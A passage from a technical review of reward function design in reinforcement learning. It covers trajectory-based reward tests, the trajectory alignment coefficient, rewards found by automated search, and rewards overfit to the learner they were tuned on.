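3. Adjust the weights until the reward ranks outcomes and gambles as the designer does.
4. Evaluate the result, and return to an earlier step if it reveals a problem.

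Knox also recommends rewards whose return has a plain meaning. Suppose an agent must cross a grid to a goal as quickly as possible. If every step gives a reward of -1, the return is the negative of the travel time, so maximising it means arriving sooner. If every step towards the goal gives a reward of 1 instead, the agent can keep collecting rewards without arriving, like the bicycle that rode in circles. A third version gives -1 only for steps that do not lead towards the goal. This works on the original map, but it goes wrong if somebody moves the goal or the designer misjudged the route.

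If a designer still wants shaping, the lecture advises writing it as a separate function and plotting both the shaped and true returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return stays flat, the agent is collecting bonuses without getting better at the task.

The advice is to leave discounting out of the definition of any task that ends, because people do not value outcomes that way. The learner can still use its own discount factor if it needs one. Knox suggests working out how soon a reward loses 90 per cent of its value. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this takes 2.2 seconds at a discount factor of 0.9 and 23 seconds at 0.99. One of the ten driving papers used 0.9, which gives a collision five seconds ahead about half a per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

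Choosing the outcome variables can be difficult too. Knox and colleagues considered measuring progress as the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers would much rather commute with the second. They also found it hard to weigh variables in different units and suggested converting them to money where possible. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

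Shi and Knox propose finding the weights through hypothetical choices. If a reward depends only on a trip's time and cost, a person who prefers a 20-minute trip for $10 to a 30-minute trip for $5 would pay $5 more to save ten minutes, and so values a minute at more than 50 cents. The next question uses a different exchange rate, chosen to rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. The number of questions therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of variables. This guarantee assumes that a weighted sum can represent the person's preferences and that the person answers consistently. Shi and Knox have not tested the method on people.

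### A score for partial agreement

A single failed comparison proves that a reward is faulty, but it doesn't tell the designer whether a revision has brought the reward closer to what people want. In 2025 Muslimani and colleagues proposed a score for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by return, pair by pair:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

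P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number that they rank in opposite ways. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only in the person's judgement. The score runs from −1, when the rankings are exactly opposed, to 1, when they are identical. The formula is called Kendall's tau-b.

The paper's four-item example uses the driving returns from Knox's lecture and treats the policy that crashes one time in ten as a separate item.

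| Item | Return | Rank by return | Rank by a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% success, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Certain crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four items make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, the gamble against parking, so σ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. If the crash penalty were 90 instead of 50, the gamble would return 0 and tie with parking. Then P = 5, Q = 0 and X₀ = 1, and σ would rise to 5 / √(5 × 6) = 0.91. With any penalty above 90, σ would be 1.

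A weakness of this score is that it counts every pair equally. A reward that ranked two harmless outcomes in the wrong order would also score 0.67, although the pair in the table determines whether the car should be on the road.

Muslimani and colleagues proved that multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the score unchanged. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged in tasks that never end, provided that the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. The score therefore doesn't penalise a designer for using this safe form of shaping under those conditions.

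### Tests with practitioners

The 11 practitioners chose between pairs of Hungry-Thirsty rewards under three conditions. In each, they had an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with videos.

| Information about the two rewards | Better reward chosen | Workload (scale of 1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| Coefficient added | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
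| Coefficient and a chart of the two rankings added | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The gains in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not, and the times exclude the work of ranking the trajectories. The setup also favoured the coefficient, because the "expert" ranking came from the same task metric that Muslimani and colleagues used to decide which reward had trained better agents. The study shows that a score based on a correct ranking helps people choose between rewards, but not how well the score works when the ranking comes from a fallible person.

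Participants in the 2026 follow-up set the reward weights for Lunar Lander themselves, which was closer to real design work. Muslimani and colleagues showed the coefficient to six participants but not to the control group. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards reached the landing pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the control group. Both groups could see the return of each trajectory, so the coefficient only summarised information that the control group already had. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because there were so few participants and results varied widely within each group. The coefficient also saved little effort, since participants who saw it still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, only slightly less often than the control group.

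### Training a reward to raise the score

Because manual tuning stayed so laborious, Muslimani and colleagues turned the coefficient into a training objective. The original can't serve directly. It counts pairs, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it exactly the same and gives a learning algorithm no direction in which to improve. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces the count with a smooth curve:

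average over all pairs of y × tanh(α × [G₁ − G₂])

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. A pair adds nearly 1 when the preferred trajectory has a much higher return than the other, and nearly −1 when it has a much lower one. As α grows, the curve approaches a step and the average approaches the original coefficient.

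Rewards are usually learned from preferences with a cross-entropy loss, which penalises a wrong ranking more heavily the more confident it is, so a few mislabelled pairs can have a large influence. Soft-TAC's loss curve flattens out for such pairs, so they have little effect on training.

In Gran Turismo 7, a racing simulator, the researchers used 1,429 pairs that they had labelled by lap time to learn how heavily to reward progress along the track. Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0 and cross-entropy a weight of 0.5. Agents trained with the Soft-TAC weight averaged laps of 271 seconds, compared with 278 for cross-entropy and 276 for the default reward. In Lunar Lander, agents reached the pad in 70 per cent of attempts with Soft-TAC and 50 per cent with cross-entropy, a difference that chance could explain. Agents trained on the simulator's own reward reached it every time. In two other control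 tasks, agents trained on either kind of learned reward performed much worse than agents trained on the true one.

### Mistaken preferences and missing outcomes

All these methods assume that the stated preferences are right. Muslimani and colleagues warn that preferences that don't reflect a person's real beliefs could make the coefficient misleading. The follow-up proves that, in the limit of large α, labelling errors don't change the best reward under Soft-TAC as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. This covers lapses of attention, but not a mistake that most judges share, such as preferring a landing that only looks gentle on video. Ignoring the few pairs that a reward gets badly wrong is also risky, because they may be correct judgements about rare accidents.

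The choice of trajectories matters just as much. A designer who tested P23's reward only on layouts with the food near the water would find nothing wrong. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. They found that scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200. That is encouraging for a 4 × 4 grid, but driving in a city can go wrong in many more ways, so testing it may take more trajectories.

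Collecting preferences over imaginary trajectories lets a designer ask about disasters without causing them. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses language models to propose a few measurable outcomes for a task and a plausible range for each. The system then combines values from those ranges into imaginary trajectories, asks for preferences between the most informative pairs and fits the reward function's weights to the answers.

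In an insulin-dosing task, a language model judged the pairs of trajectories using a realistic written description of the goal. The resulting reward had a coefficient of 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. In one highway task, however, the coefficient fell from 0.27 to about zero. No people judged the pairs in these experiments, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about trajectories that may be physically impossible.

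A reward that ranks a varied set of outcomes perfectly may still be invalid, because training favours whichever behaviour earns the most, including behaviour that nobody thought to compare. Suppose a designer had tested the bicycle reward on a dozen rides, only some of which reached the goal. The reward might have ranked them all correctly even though the highest-earning policy was to ride in circles. Designers therefore need to train agents as well and watch for strange behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of a strange trajectory and comparing it with the return of the same trajectory, changed just enough to remove the fault. If the faulty version earns more, the reward probably contains a loophole.

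## Rewards found by search, and why the best one may not match the goal

Trajectory tests compare a reward function with what people want. An automated search usually skips that comparison and keeps the reward that leads to the highest score on the task metric, even if it ranks outcomes in an order its designer would reject.

### The optimal reward

Singh and colleagues (2009) defined the optimal reward as the one that leads a given learner to score highest on the task metric over its lifetime, averaged over random outcomes and the environments it might face. The optimal reward may therefore differ between learners. If the candidates include the task metric written as a reward, the optimal reward must do at least as well as that one, but the definition doesn't guarantee that any candidate does better.

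Singh and colleagues limited rewards to a grid of values and simulated every one. For each reward, they tried several learning rates and exploration rates (how often the agent acts at random), averaged the task metric over many sampled environments, and kept the score from the settings that worked best for that reward.

### A small penalty for thirst

In Hungry-Thirsty, the candidates assigned a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four conditions. The learner was Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.99 and initial estimates close to zero. This was the best of the 3,240 rewards:

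| Condition of the agent | Task metric | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry but thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The task metric does not count thirst, but under this reward a hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step when it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst included a penalty of this kind. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value helped. Under some other rewards, agents were thirsty far less often but ate too little.

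The searched reward avoids this trap, which caught many of the experts. An agent that stays at the water is always hungry, so it gets a slightly negative reward on every step. By the rough method applied earlier to P23's reward, an agent that commutes averages slightly more than zero, even when the food is 16 steps away.

Copying the task metric, as [0, 0, 1, 1] does, gave very poor results within the 75,000-step lifetime. Singh and colleagues suspect that the zeros caused this. When an ordinary step has a reward of −0.05 and the learning rate is 0.1, trying an action lowers its estimated return from about 0 to about −0.005. Untried actions still have estimates within 0.001 of zero, so the agent tries those next. When an ordinary step has a reward of 0, the agent has no such reason to try something new before its first meal. The best reward that ignored thirst could also encourage exploration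 through negative values for hunger, but it still performed worse than rewards that penalised thirst.

An agent that has just eaten cannot choose whether it is thirsty, so the higher reward for being thirsty in the table's last two rows does not mean the agent should prefer thirst. Thirst returns at random on one step in ten, so a successful meal gives a reward of 0.5 nine times out of ten and 1.0 otherwise, for an average of 0.55. A reward function that gave 0.55 in both conditions would have the same best policy.

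Singh and colleagues left both conditions out of their analysis of the thirst penalty because the conditions occur so rarely. A state that the learner seldom visits has little effect on its score, so the search has little basis for choosing one value over another for that state. The differences between the top few of 3,240 noisy averages may also be due to luck, although the gap between the best reward and the best one that ignores thirst was much too large to be explained that way.

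### Opening boxes with nothing in them

The same researchers built a second domain, called Boxes, on the same 6 × 6 grid. Two boxes stand in randomly chosen corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the food disappears after one step, so the agent must eat at once. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. The task metric is the number of meals. The 54,000 candidate rewards depend on hunger and on the state of each box.

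In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward for this version penalized a hungry agent by 0.05 on most steps but by only 0.01 when a box was half open. Agents trained on it learned where the boxes were and how to open them while they were still empty, and ate at a nearly constant rate once food appeared. Agents trained on the best reward based only on eating had to learn at that point that opening boxes leads to food.

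*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), a longer account of the work by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, lists the rewards for a version of the experiment with food available throughout. The best reward gave 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box and 0.3 or 0.7 for a meal, depending on the state of the other box. Agents trained on it learned to run back and forth between the boxes. This worked better than waiting beside one box, as agents rewarded only for eating mostly did, because a box takes ten steps on average to close and walking to the other usually takes fewer. Some other rewards kept both boxes open even more often, but agents trained on them did not stop to eat.

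### Why a limited learner needs different guidance

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, explains these results by the limits of the learner. If a designer could choose any rule for turning past experience into actions, however much computation it needed, the best rule would already achieve the highest expected score possible in that environment, and changing the reward could not improve on it. A searched reward can help only if limited time, memory or planning, or an inaccurate model of the world, keeps the learner below that score. In Hungry-Thirsty, for example, Q-learning would eventually find the best policy, but the agent's life is too short.

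Sorg tested the idea by varying how far an agent could plan. The agent moved among three corridors, with a worm at the end of one. Whenever the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could see the worm, but planning a route to it sometimes required looking eight steps ahead. An agent that looked fewer steps ahead often predicted zero reward for every action, so it chose at random.

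The searched reward added a bonus for actions that the agent had not taken recently in the same situation. With no look-ahead, both this reward and the task metric produced random behaviour. With eight or more steps of look-ahead, the task metric produced the best behaviour and the bonus added nothing. In between, the searched reward did better than the task metric, and in some cases it improved behaviour as much as two extra steps of look-ahead would have.

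In a related experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent could see the worm only when standing on it, and it did not remember which corridors it had checked. It planned as if its current view contained everything relevant, so it expected food in places where it had once eaten.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 60.5 |
| Best found by search | 408.7 |

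Training on the goal was worse than acting at random because the agent kept returning to the same empty spot. The searched reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to the quantity 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that situation. An action last taken 50 steps ago therefore earned about 0.97, compared with 0.147 for eating a worm. This reward badly misstates what the designer wanted, but it worked because it sent an agent that didn't keep track of where it had looked round the corridors systematically. In longer runs, Sorg found that the agent with the searched reward ate about two-thirds as many worms per step as one that did keep track.

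The agent in Sorg's Dark Room experiment had a faulty map. Two neighbouring squares in the room looked identical to it, so it could not learn to cross them and kept going in and out on the same side. The reward found by search penalised places where the agent's predictions had been failing. With this reward, the agent took the long way round and ate more than six times as often, nearly the best any agent could do without using the room.

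### A reward that reverses the designer's preferences

These rewards add something to the goal, but the best reward in Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment sometimes contradicted it. An agent could eat worms where it found them or carry one to a pond and use it to catch a fish. The designer valued a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps because the agent had to carry the worm to the pond without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward at lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

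| Length of life | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 steps | Slightly positive | Zero |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 steps | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 steps or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

In the middle range, the agent had time to learn to fish but not enough time left to profit from it. The search therefore selected a reward that punished eating fish, the outcome the designer valued most. In the terms used here, the reward is invalid because its best policy never eats a fish, but it was the best choice for an agent with 20,000 steps to live. An agent that lived longer would keep eating worms under the same reward, so the reward would become a bad choice even if the task stayed the same.

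The designer's own values also did worse in long lifetimes. Sorg made the comparison fairer by adding whichever constant helped those values most, but agents trained on them needed lifetimes of about 40,000 steps before fishing became worthwhile, compared with 26,000 for the searched rewards.

Potential-based shaping cannot produce these effects because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Singh and colleagues argue that this guarantee has little value when the learner can't reach the best policy anyway. The forgetful agent got stuck by following the policy that looked best under its faulty model. It needed a lasting change in what it pursued, but shaping acts like a first guess that experience gradually overwrites.

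### Whether the search pays for itself

A better reward is of limited use if finding it takes more computation than improving the learner directly. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) separate two claims that earlier work had conflated. Weak mitigation means that a given learner does better with some other reward than with the task metric as its reward, however much computation it takes to find that reward. Strong mitigation means that a designer with a fixed amount of computation gets better results by using part of it to find a reward than by using all of it for planning.

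To test for strong mitigation, they built agents with one part that planned actions and another that adjusted the reward while the agent ran. They compared these two-part agents with ordinary planners given the same computing time per decision. In a small version of the worm task, the two-part agents did better when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the ordinary planner could look far enough ahead to do better without adjusting the reward.

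The method also worked in Othello, a board game with about 10²⁸ positions. The reward had 64 adjustable weights, one for each square. With the same planning settings, learning the reward nearly doubled the time per move in one case, but the two-part agent still played better when both kinds of agent had the same amount of time. Both always faced the same opponent program, so the learned weights may partly reflect that opponent's weaknesses.

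The gains did not appear in every case. In a task where a taxi collects and delivers passengers, an agent limited to a single reward did poorly, because the useful subgoal depended on whether the passenger was already in the car. An agent that could switch rewards did well when it knew the rules of the environment but poorly when it had to learn them at the same time. Strong mitigation is also a stricter test than some designers need, because a reward that takes a lot of computation to find can still be worth having if many agents use it for a long time.

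### Replacing exhaustive search

Trying every candidate becomes impractical as the reward gains more numbers. With ten possible values for each number, a reward with four numbers has 10,000 versions and one with ten numbers has 10 billion. Even the small searches depended on human judgement, since Singh and colleagues chose the values to try in Boxes after experimenting with the domain. Later methods use the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next.

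**Genetic programming** searches over small programs instead of lists of numbers. It trains a learner with each program as its reward, keeps the programs whose learners score well, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to Hungry-Thirsty. Given only hunger and thirst as inputs, it found a reward that beat the best one from the exhaustive search, because it could use values between grid points. Adding the agent's position helped slightly. Adding up to four meaningless random inputs slowed progress relatively little, which suggests that the search can find the inputs that matter. A person still chose the inputs, the learner, the range of environments and the score used to select programs.

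Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, say that such a search is particularly useful when the agent may face many environments, when its environment changes or when its life is short. William Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that the improvement seems slight in their unchanging environments and larger when the environment changes or the agent's life is short. That pattern fits Sorg's explanation, since change and lack of time both keep a learner from reaching its best policy.

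**Gradient ascent** improves one reward during a single life. Sorg's method, called policy gradient for reward design, estimates how a small change in each reward weight would change the agent's actions, and through them the task metric. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that should help:

θ ← θ + η∇U(θ)

Here θ is the list of weights, U(θ) is the expected score on the task metric, ∇U(θ) is its slope with respect to each weight, and η sets the step size. This method produced the Othello weights. It requires a planner whose choices change smoothly as the reward changes, because a planner that jumps from one action to another gives no usable slope. People must also supply the features to be weighted and a task metric that the agent can observe as it runs. A more recent method, *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, uses gradients to improve the process that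 proposes rewards made from preset building blocks.

**Population-based training** trains many agents in parallel, periodically replacing weak agents with copies of stronger ones and slightly altering the copies' settings, including their internal rewards. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two uses in team games. In a first-person video game, the method learned frequent internal rewards. In simulated football, it adjusted the weights of several shaping rewards and the discount rate for each. Both projects aimed to align short-term rewards with the team's result, which arrives rarely and late. The designers still had to decide which intermediate events could earn a reward and what counted as team success.

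AutoRL, developed at Google, automatically tunes the weights of a reward function. A person writes the reward terms and a separate task metric. The system trains agents with different weights, scores them on the metric and uses the results to choose the next weights. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) used it to train a wheeled robot in simulation. The reward for reaching a target had six hand-written terms, covering time, distance, collisions, turning, clearance from obstacles and arrival. The metric measured only whether the robot arrived.

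The search trained 1,000 agents and took 12 days. In large simulated buildings not used in training, the resulting policy reached its target in 89 per cent of trials, compared with 86.5 per cent for a hand-tuned one. On a path-following task, the figures were 98.7 and 88.3 per cent. The hand-tuned robot tended to twirl, alternating between forward and reverse, although its sensor could not detect obstacles behind it. The searched rewards account for only part of the improvement, because AutoRL also tuned the size of the neural networks.

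Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of the reward by leaving the learner at its default settings. They tested two learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, on four simulated tasks, with bodies ranging from a four-legged "ant" to a running humanoid. They chose each new set of reward weights using a statistical model of how earlier sets had scored. Searching for a reward beat tuning the learner's settings on all four tasks with SAC, but on only two with PPO.

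The weights that AutoRL finds are no easier to interpret than the numbers from Hungry-Thirsty. In the navigation reward, the penalty for a collision is 0.12, about a quarter of the 0.446 penalty for each time step. But the reward also includes a term that rewards the robot at every step for its distance from the nearest obstacle, and this term provides much of the discouragement from collisions. In a task where a humanoid must stand up, the search gave the survival bonus a weight of 0.97 with SAC and 0.02 with PPO. Episodes of the standard task don't end early, so every behaviour earns the same bonus and its weight hardly matters.

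Faust and colleagues also found that the metric needs some of the qualities of a good reward, such as giving credit for partial progress. If the search had scored the humanoid only on whether it reached its full standing height of about 1.4 metres, which few agents managed, an agent that had learned to sit up or kneel would have scored no better than one that lay still. They instead scored agents on the height they reached, so the search could build on partial progress. The best SAC agent under that metric rose steadily to just above a kneel. When they chose rewards by the task's standard score, which combines height with penalties for effort and impact, the best SAC agent repeatedly stood up fully and fell over.

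## When a reward suits only the learner it was tuned on

A reward function that works well with one learner can fail with another, even when the task and environment stay the same. Booth and colleagues call such a reward overfit. Alongside their study of experts, they trained agents on thousands of Hungry-Thirsty rewards to see how much a reward's success depends on the learner.

### The definition

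In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits if it beats a rival on the examples used to train it but loses to that rival on new examples. Booth and colleagues carry this over to reward design. Candidate rewards take the place of models, and the learners on which the designer tries them take the place of training examples. A reward r₁ is overfit to a set of learners D₁ if some other reward r₂ satisfies both of these conditions:

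F(r₁, D₁) > F(r₂, D₁)

F(r₁, D) < F(r₂, D)

Here F(r, D) is the average task metric of agents trained on reward r by the learners in D, a wider collection that includes D₁. In the full definition, the environment can also vary.

Two rewards from the experiments meet these conditions. Each score below is the total number of steps a Q-learning agent spent without hunger over 2,000 training episodes, averaged over 1,000 agents. The scores are midpoints of the ranges that Booth and colleagues report.

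| Reward | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,000 | 54,000 | 76,000 |
| [−0.1, −0.1, 1.0, 0.05] | 87,000 | 77,000 | 82,000 |

The first reward scores best at the lower learning rate but not on average across the two rates, so it is overfit to the lower rate if D weights both equally. But the same reward held up well when the discount factor changed, scoring about 98,000 at 0.99, 107,000 at 0.8 and 101,000 at 0.5. At 0.8 and 0.5, it did at least as well as the rewards that had originally ranked first there. Whether a reward is overfit therefore depends on which other learners it is meant for.

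### Ranking 5,196 rewards

For the main experiment, Booth and colleagues built rewards from nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped those that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward under several settings and ranked the rewards by the task metric accumulated during training. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau-b, the statistic that the trajectory alignment coefficient is based on.

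| Settings compared | Correlation | Pairs ranked the same way, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 55.5% |

Two unrelated rankings would agree on 50 per cent of pairs, so knowing which of two rewards did better under one setting barely helped predict which would do better under another.

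Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best as well as how the agent learns, so the discount-factor results mix two effects. The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5] scored about 99,000 at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 10,000 at 0.5, and a short calculation suggests why. Under this reward, a hungry agent loses 0.05 per step when thirsty and 0.1 when not, so drinking lowers its reward until it eats. The food is at least five steps away. At 0.99, a meal five steps ahead keeps 95 per cent of its value, which easily outweighs that loss. At 0.5 it keeps only 3 per cent, and the agent does better by staying thirsty. The learning-rate result doesn't have this complication, because the learning rate affects how the agent learns but not which policy is best.

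The correlations may still exaggerate the problem for a working designer. Each score averages only ten runs, and random variation between runs pushes a rank correlation towards zero. The statistic also gives the order of two bad rewards as much weight as the order of two good ones, and the 5,196 rewards include some that nobody would write, such as one that penalises an agent for being neither hungry nor thirsty. But noise does not explain the largest differences, which all remained when Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 more agents on each of the most extreme cases. One reward scored about 13,000 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 94,000 at 0.8.

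### Four algorithms and 107 expert rewards

Booth and colleagues then changed the algorithm, comparing Q-learning with three methods that use neural networks: DDQN, which estimates the return of each action, and PPO and A2C, which adjust the policy directly. Training one network-based agent took three to eleven minutes, so they tested only 107 rewards, all written by participants in the expert study and all valid in the easiest layouts.

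| Algorithms compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

With 107 rewards, correlations between about -0.13 and 0.13 could easily arise by chance. The only clear agreement is between PPO and A2C, which learn in similar ways. The best reward tested for both was the plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1]. None of the shaping that experts had added improved on it, although Singh and colleagues had found the same reward very poor for their Q-learning agents.

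The best reward for DDQN was [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0]. It scored 232,055 over 5,000 episodes, or about 46 steps without hunger in each 200-step episode. With A2C it scored 107, so the agents almost never ate. Booth and colleagues chose this case for its unusually large gap, and gaps chosen that way tend to shrink when measured again. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The difference was still large, at ninefold, but some of the A2C agents must have learned to eat.

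### Whether the experts overfit

To test whether people overfit rewards in practice, Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts. They trained agents on all of each participant's rewards, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C instead of the participant's own algorithm and settings. They counted a submission as overfit if one of the participant's discarded rewards beat it by more than 20,000 with at least one of the three algorithms. By this measure, 15 of the 22 (68 per cent) had overfit.

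The threshold of 20,000 is lower than it sounds, because it amounts to an average of four more steps without hunger per episode over 5,000 episodes. Each score was an average of ten runs, and the DDQN score in the previous example fell by 93,000 on remeasurement, so luck could produce some gaps of this size. A typical participant had tried four rewards, and three discarded rewards with three algorithms gave nine chances to cross the threshold. The test also doesn't check the first half of the definition, that the submitted reward was the better one with the participant's own learner, so someone who simply chose a bad reward would count as having overfit.

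In an appendix, Booth and colleagues use a stricter measure, under which a discarded reward must win by an average of 20,000 across all three algorithms. By that measure, 11 of 24 participants overfit, though the 24 include two people who had tried only one reward. About half is probably a fairer summary than two-thirds. The participants' bonus gave them no reason to write a reward that would work with other learners.

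Some differences in score are too large to attribute to luck. Participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The submitted reward divided by 100 is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is quite close to the discarded one. Dividing a reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best, but it does change the size of the learner's updates. Booth and colleagues suspect that large rewards combined with a high learning rate can stop a learner from settling on a policy. That would explain P20's result, though they do not report testing the scaled-down reward.

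### Evidence from larger tasks

Robotics researchers have run into the same problem. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast learning algorithm of the same name and describes using it to train a simulated humanoid robot. A reward tuned for PPO produced a natural walk with PPO, but with FastTD3 the robot made abrupt arm movements that would have made it unusable on a real machine. Stronger penalties fixed the gait with FastTD3. With the new reward, however, PPO learned slowly and the robot walked too slowly to be useful. The researchers offer this as an observation from one task and report no score for gait quality.

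*Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (2019) reports a similar reversal on simulated walking robots when comparing PPO with OpenAI-ES, which makes random changes to a policy and moves towards those that score well. OpenAI-ES did badly with rewards tuned for reinforcement learning but well once the rewards were redesigned for OpenAI-ES. PPO showed the opposite pattern on every robot except the humanoid. In similar tests, *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) found that PPO could not learn to walk without an extra incentive in the reward, while SAC depended on it less.

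Some parts of a reward are less sensitive to the learner than others. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) took several pairs of a reward weight and a learner setting, and trained PPO on Lunar Lander over a grid of 100 values of each. The best weight for distance from the pad changed a lot with the learner settings, but the best weight for tilting hardly changed. In their humanoid task, separate searches for PPO and SAC found weights in roughly similar proportions.

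Some rewards also work for learners they were not tuned on. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a neural network to produce rewards for agents that adjust their policy directly, and the same rewards also helped Q-learning agents in a small gridworld. The rewards encouraged agents to try uncertain objects and then return to the best one, which is useful for almost any learner. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) took reward code found with TD3 and used it with two other algorithms, PPO and SAC. Average success on six robot tasks rose by 34 percentage points with PPO and 20 with SAC. But the agents also received extra descriptions of their surroundings, written by the same language model. In the object-pushing task, which had one of the largest gains, TD3 succeeded 78 per cent of the time with the descriptions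 alone and 6 per cent with the reward alone, so the reward may have contributed little to the gain there.

### When fitting the learner is a fault

There is a good argument that overfitting, as Booth and colleagues define it, is often not a fault. If the best reward is by definition the one that gets the best behaviour out of a particular limited learner, then the purpose of tuning is to fit that learner. The analogy with test data is weakest here, because a model that recognises photographs has to work on new photographs, while a reward is usually no longer needed once training ends. A team that trains one robot with one algorithm loses nothing if the reward would have failed with another algorithm.

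A reward tuned on one learner can cause problems when someone reuses it with another. Designers often start from someone else's reward, as the survey of practitioners showed, but published rewards rarely come with a list of the learners on which they failed. If the reward fails on a new learner, the user may therefore blame the task or the algorithm. The same thing can happen within a project when the team upgrades its learner, as the example of the humanoid's arms showed.

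Comparisons between algorithms can also mislead. Booth and colleagues point out that removing a component from an algorithm may lower its performance only because the reward was tuned with that component in place, though researchers would normally conclude that the component helps. In the results for OpenAI-ES and PPO, the choice of reward even decided which algorithm looked better.

The comparison is even worse if researchers measure success with the tuned reward. Dierkes and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that wipes dirt off a table. The standard reward includes a bonus for touching the table, so an arm that keeps touching a half-cleaned table can earn more than one that cleans it quickly. Agents whose reward and settings were tuned together scored 136 on the cleaning task, while agents with only their settings tuned scored 132. Under the standard reward, however, the jointly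 tuned agents earned 127 and the others earned 134.

A tuned reward is also a poor guide to what its designer wanted. The best reward for DDQN, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], pays slightly more for staying at the water than for commuting when the food is 16 steps away (about 0.17 per step against 0.15, by the rough method applied earlier to P23's reward). Someone who read it as a description of the task would conclude that drinking is sometimes the goal.

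### Searches that use a single learner

Automated search has the same problem, because it normally scores every candidate with one learner. The formula for the optimal reward contains a single learner, and *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) still uses a version of it. Ma and colleagues trained all their final rewards for each task with one version of PPO, using settings that suited the human-written rewards and so favoured them in the comparison. The results do not show how any of the rewards would work with a different learner.

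Compute is the main reason for scoring candidates with only one learning algorithm. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) measures the compute a search uses by the number of candidates it evaluates, since training a policy for each one takes more compute than anything else. Scoring all the candidates with four algorithms would roughly quadruple the compute. Retesting only the finalists with other algorithms would require less. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) generates 80 candidates in each search and trains them with PPO at its default settings. Retraining the best five with two other algorithms would add ten runs to those 80.

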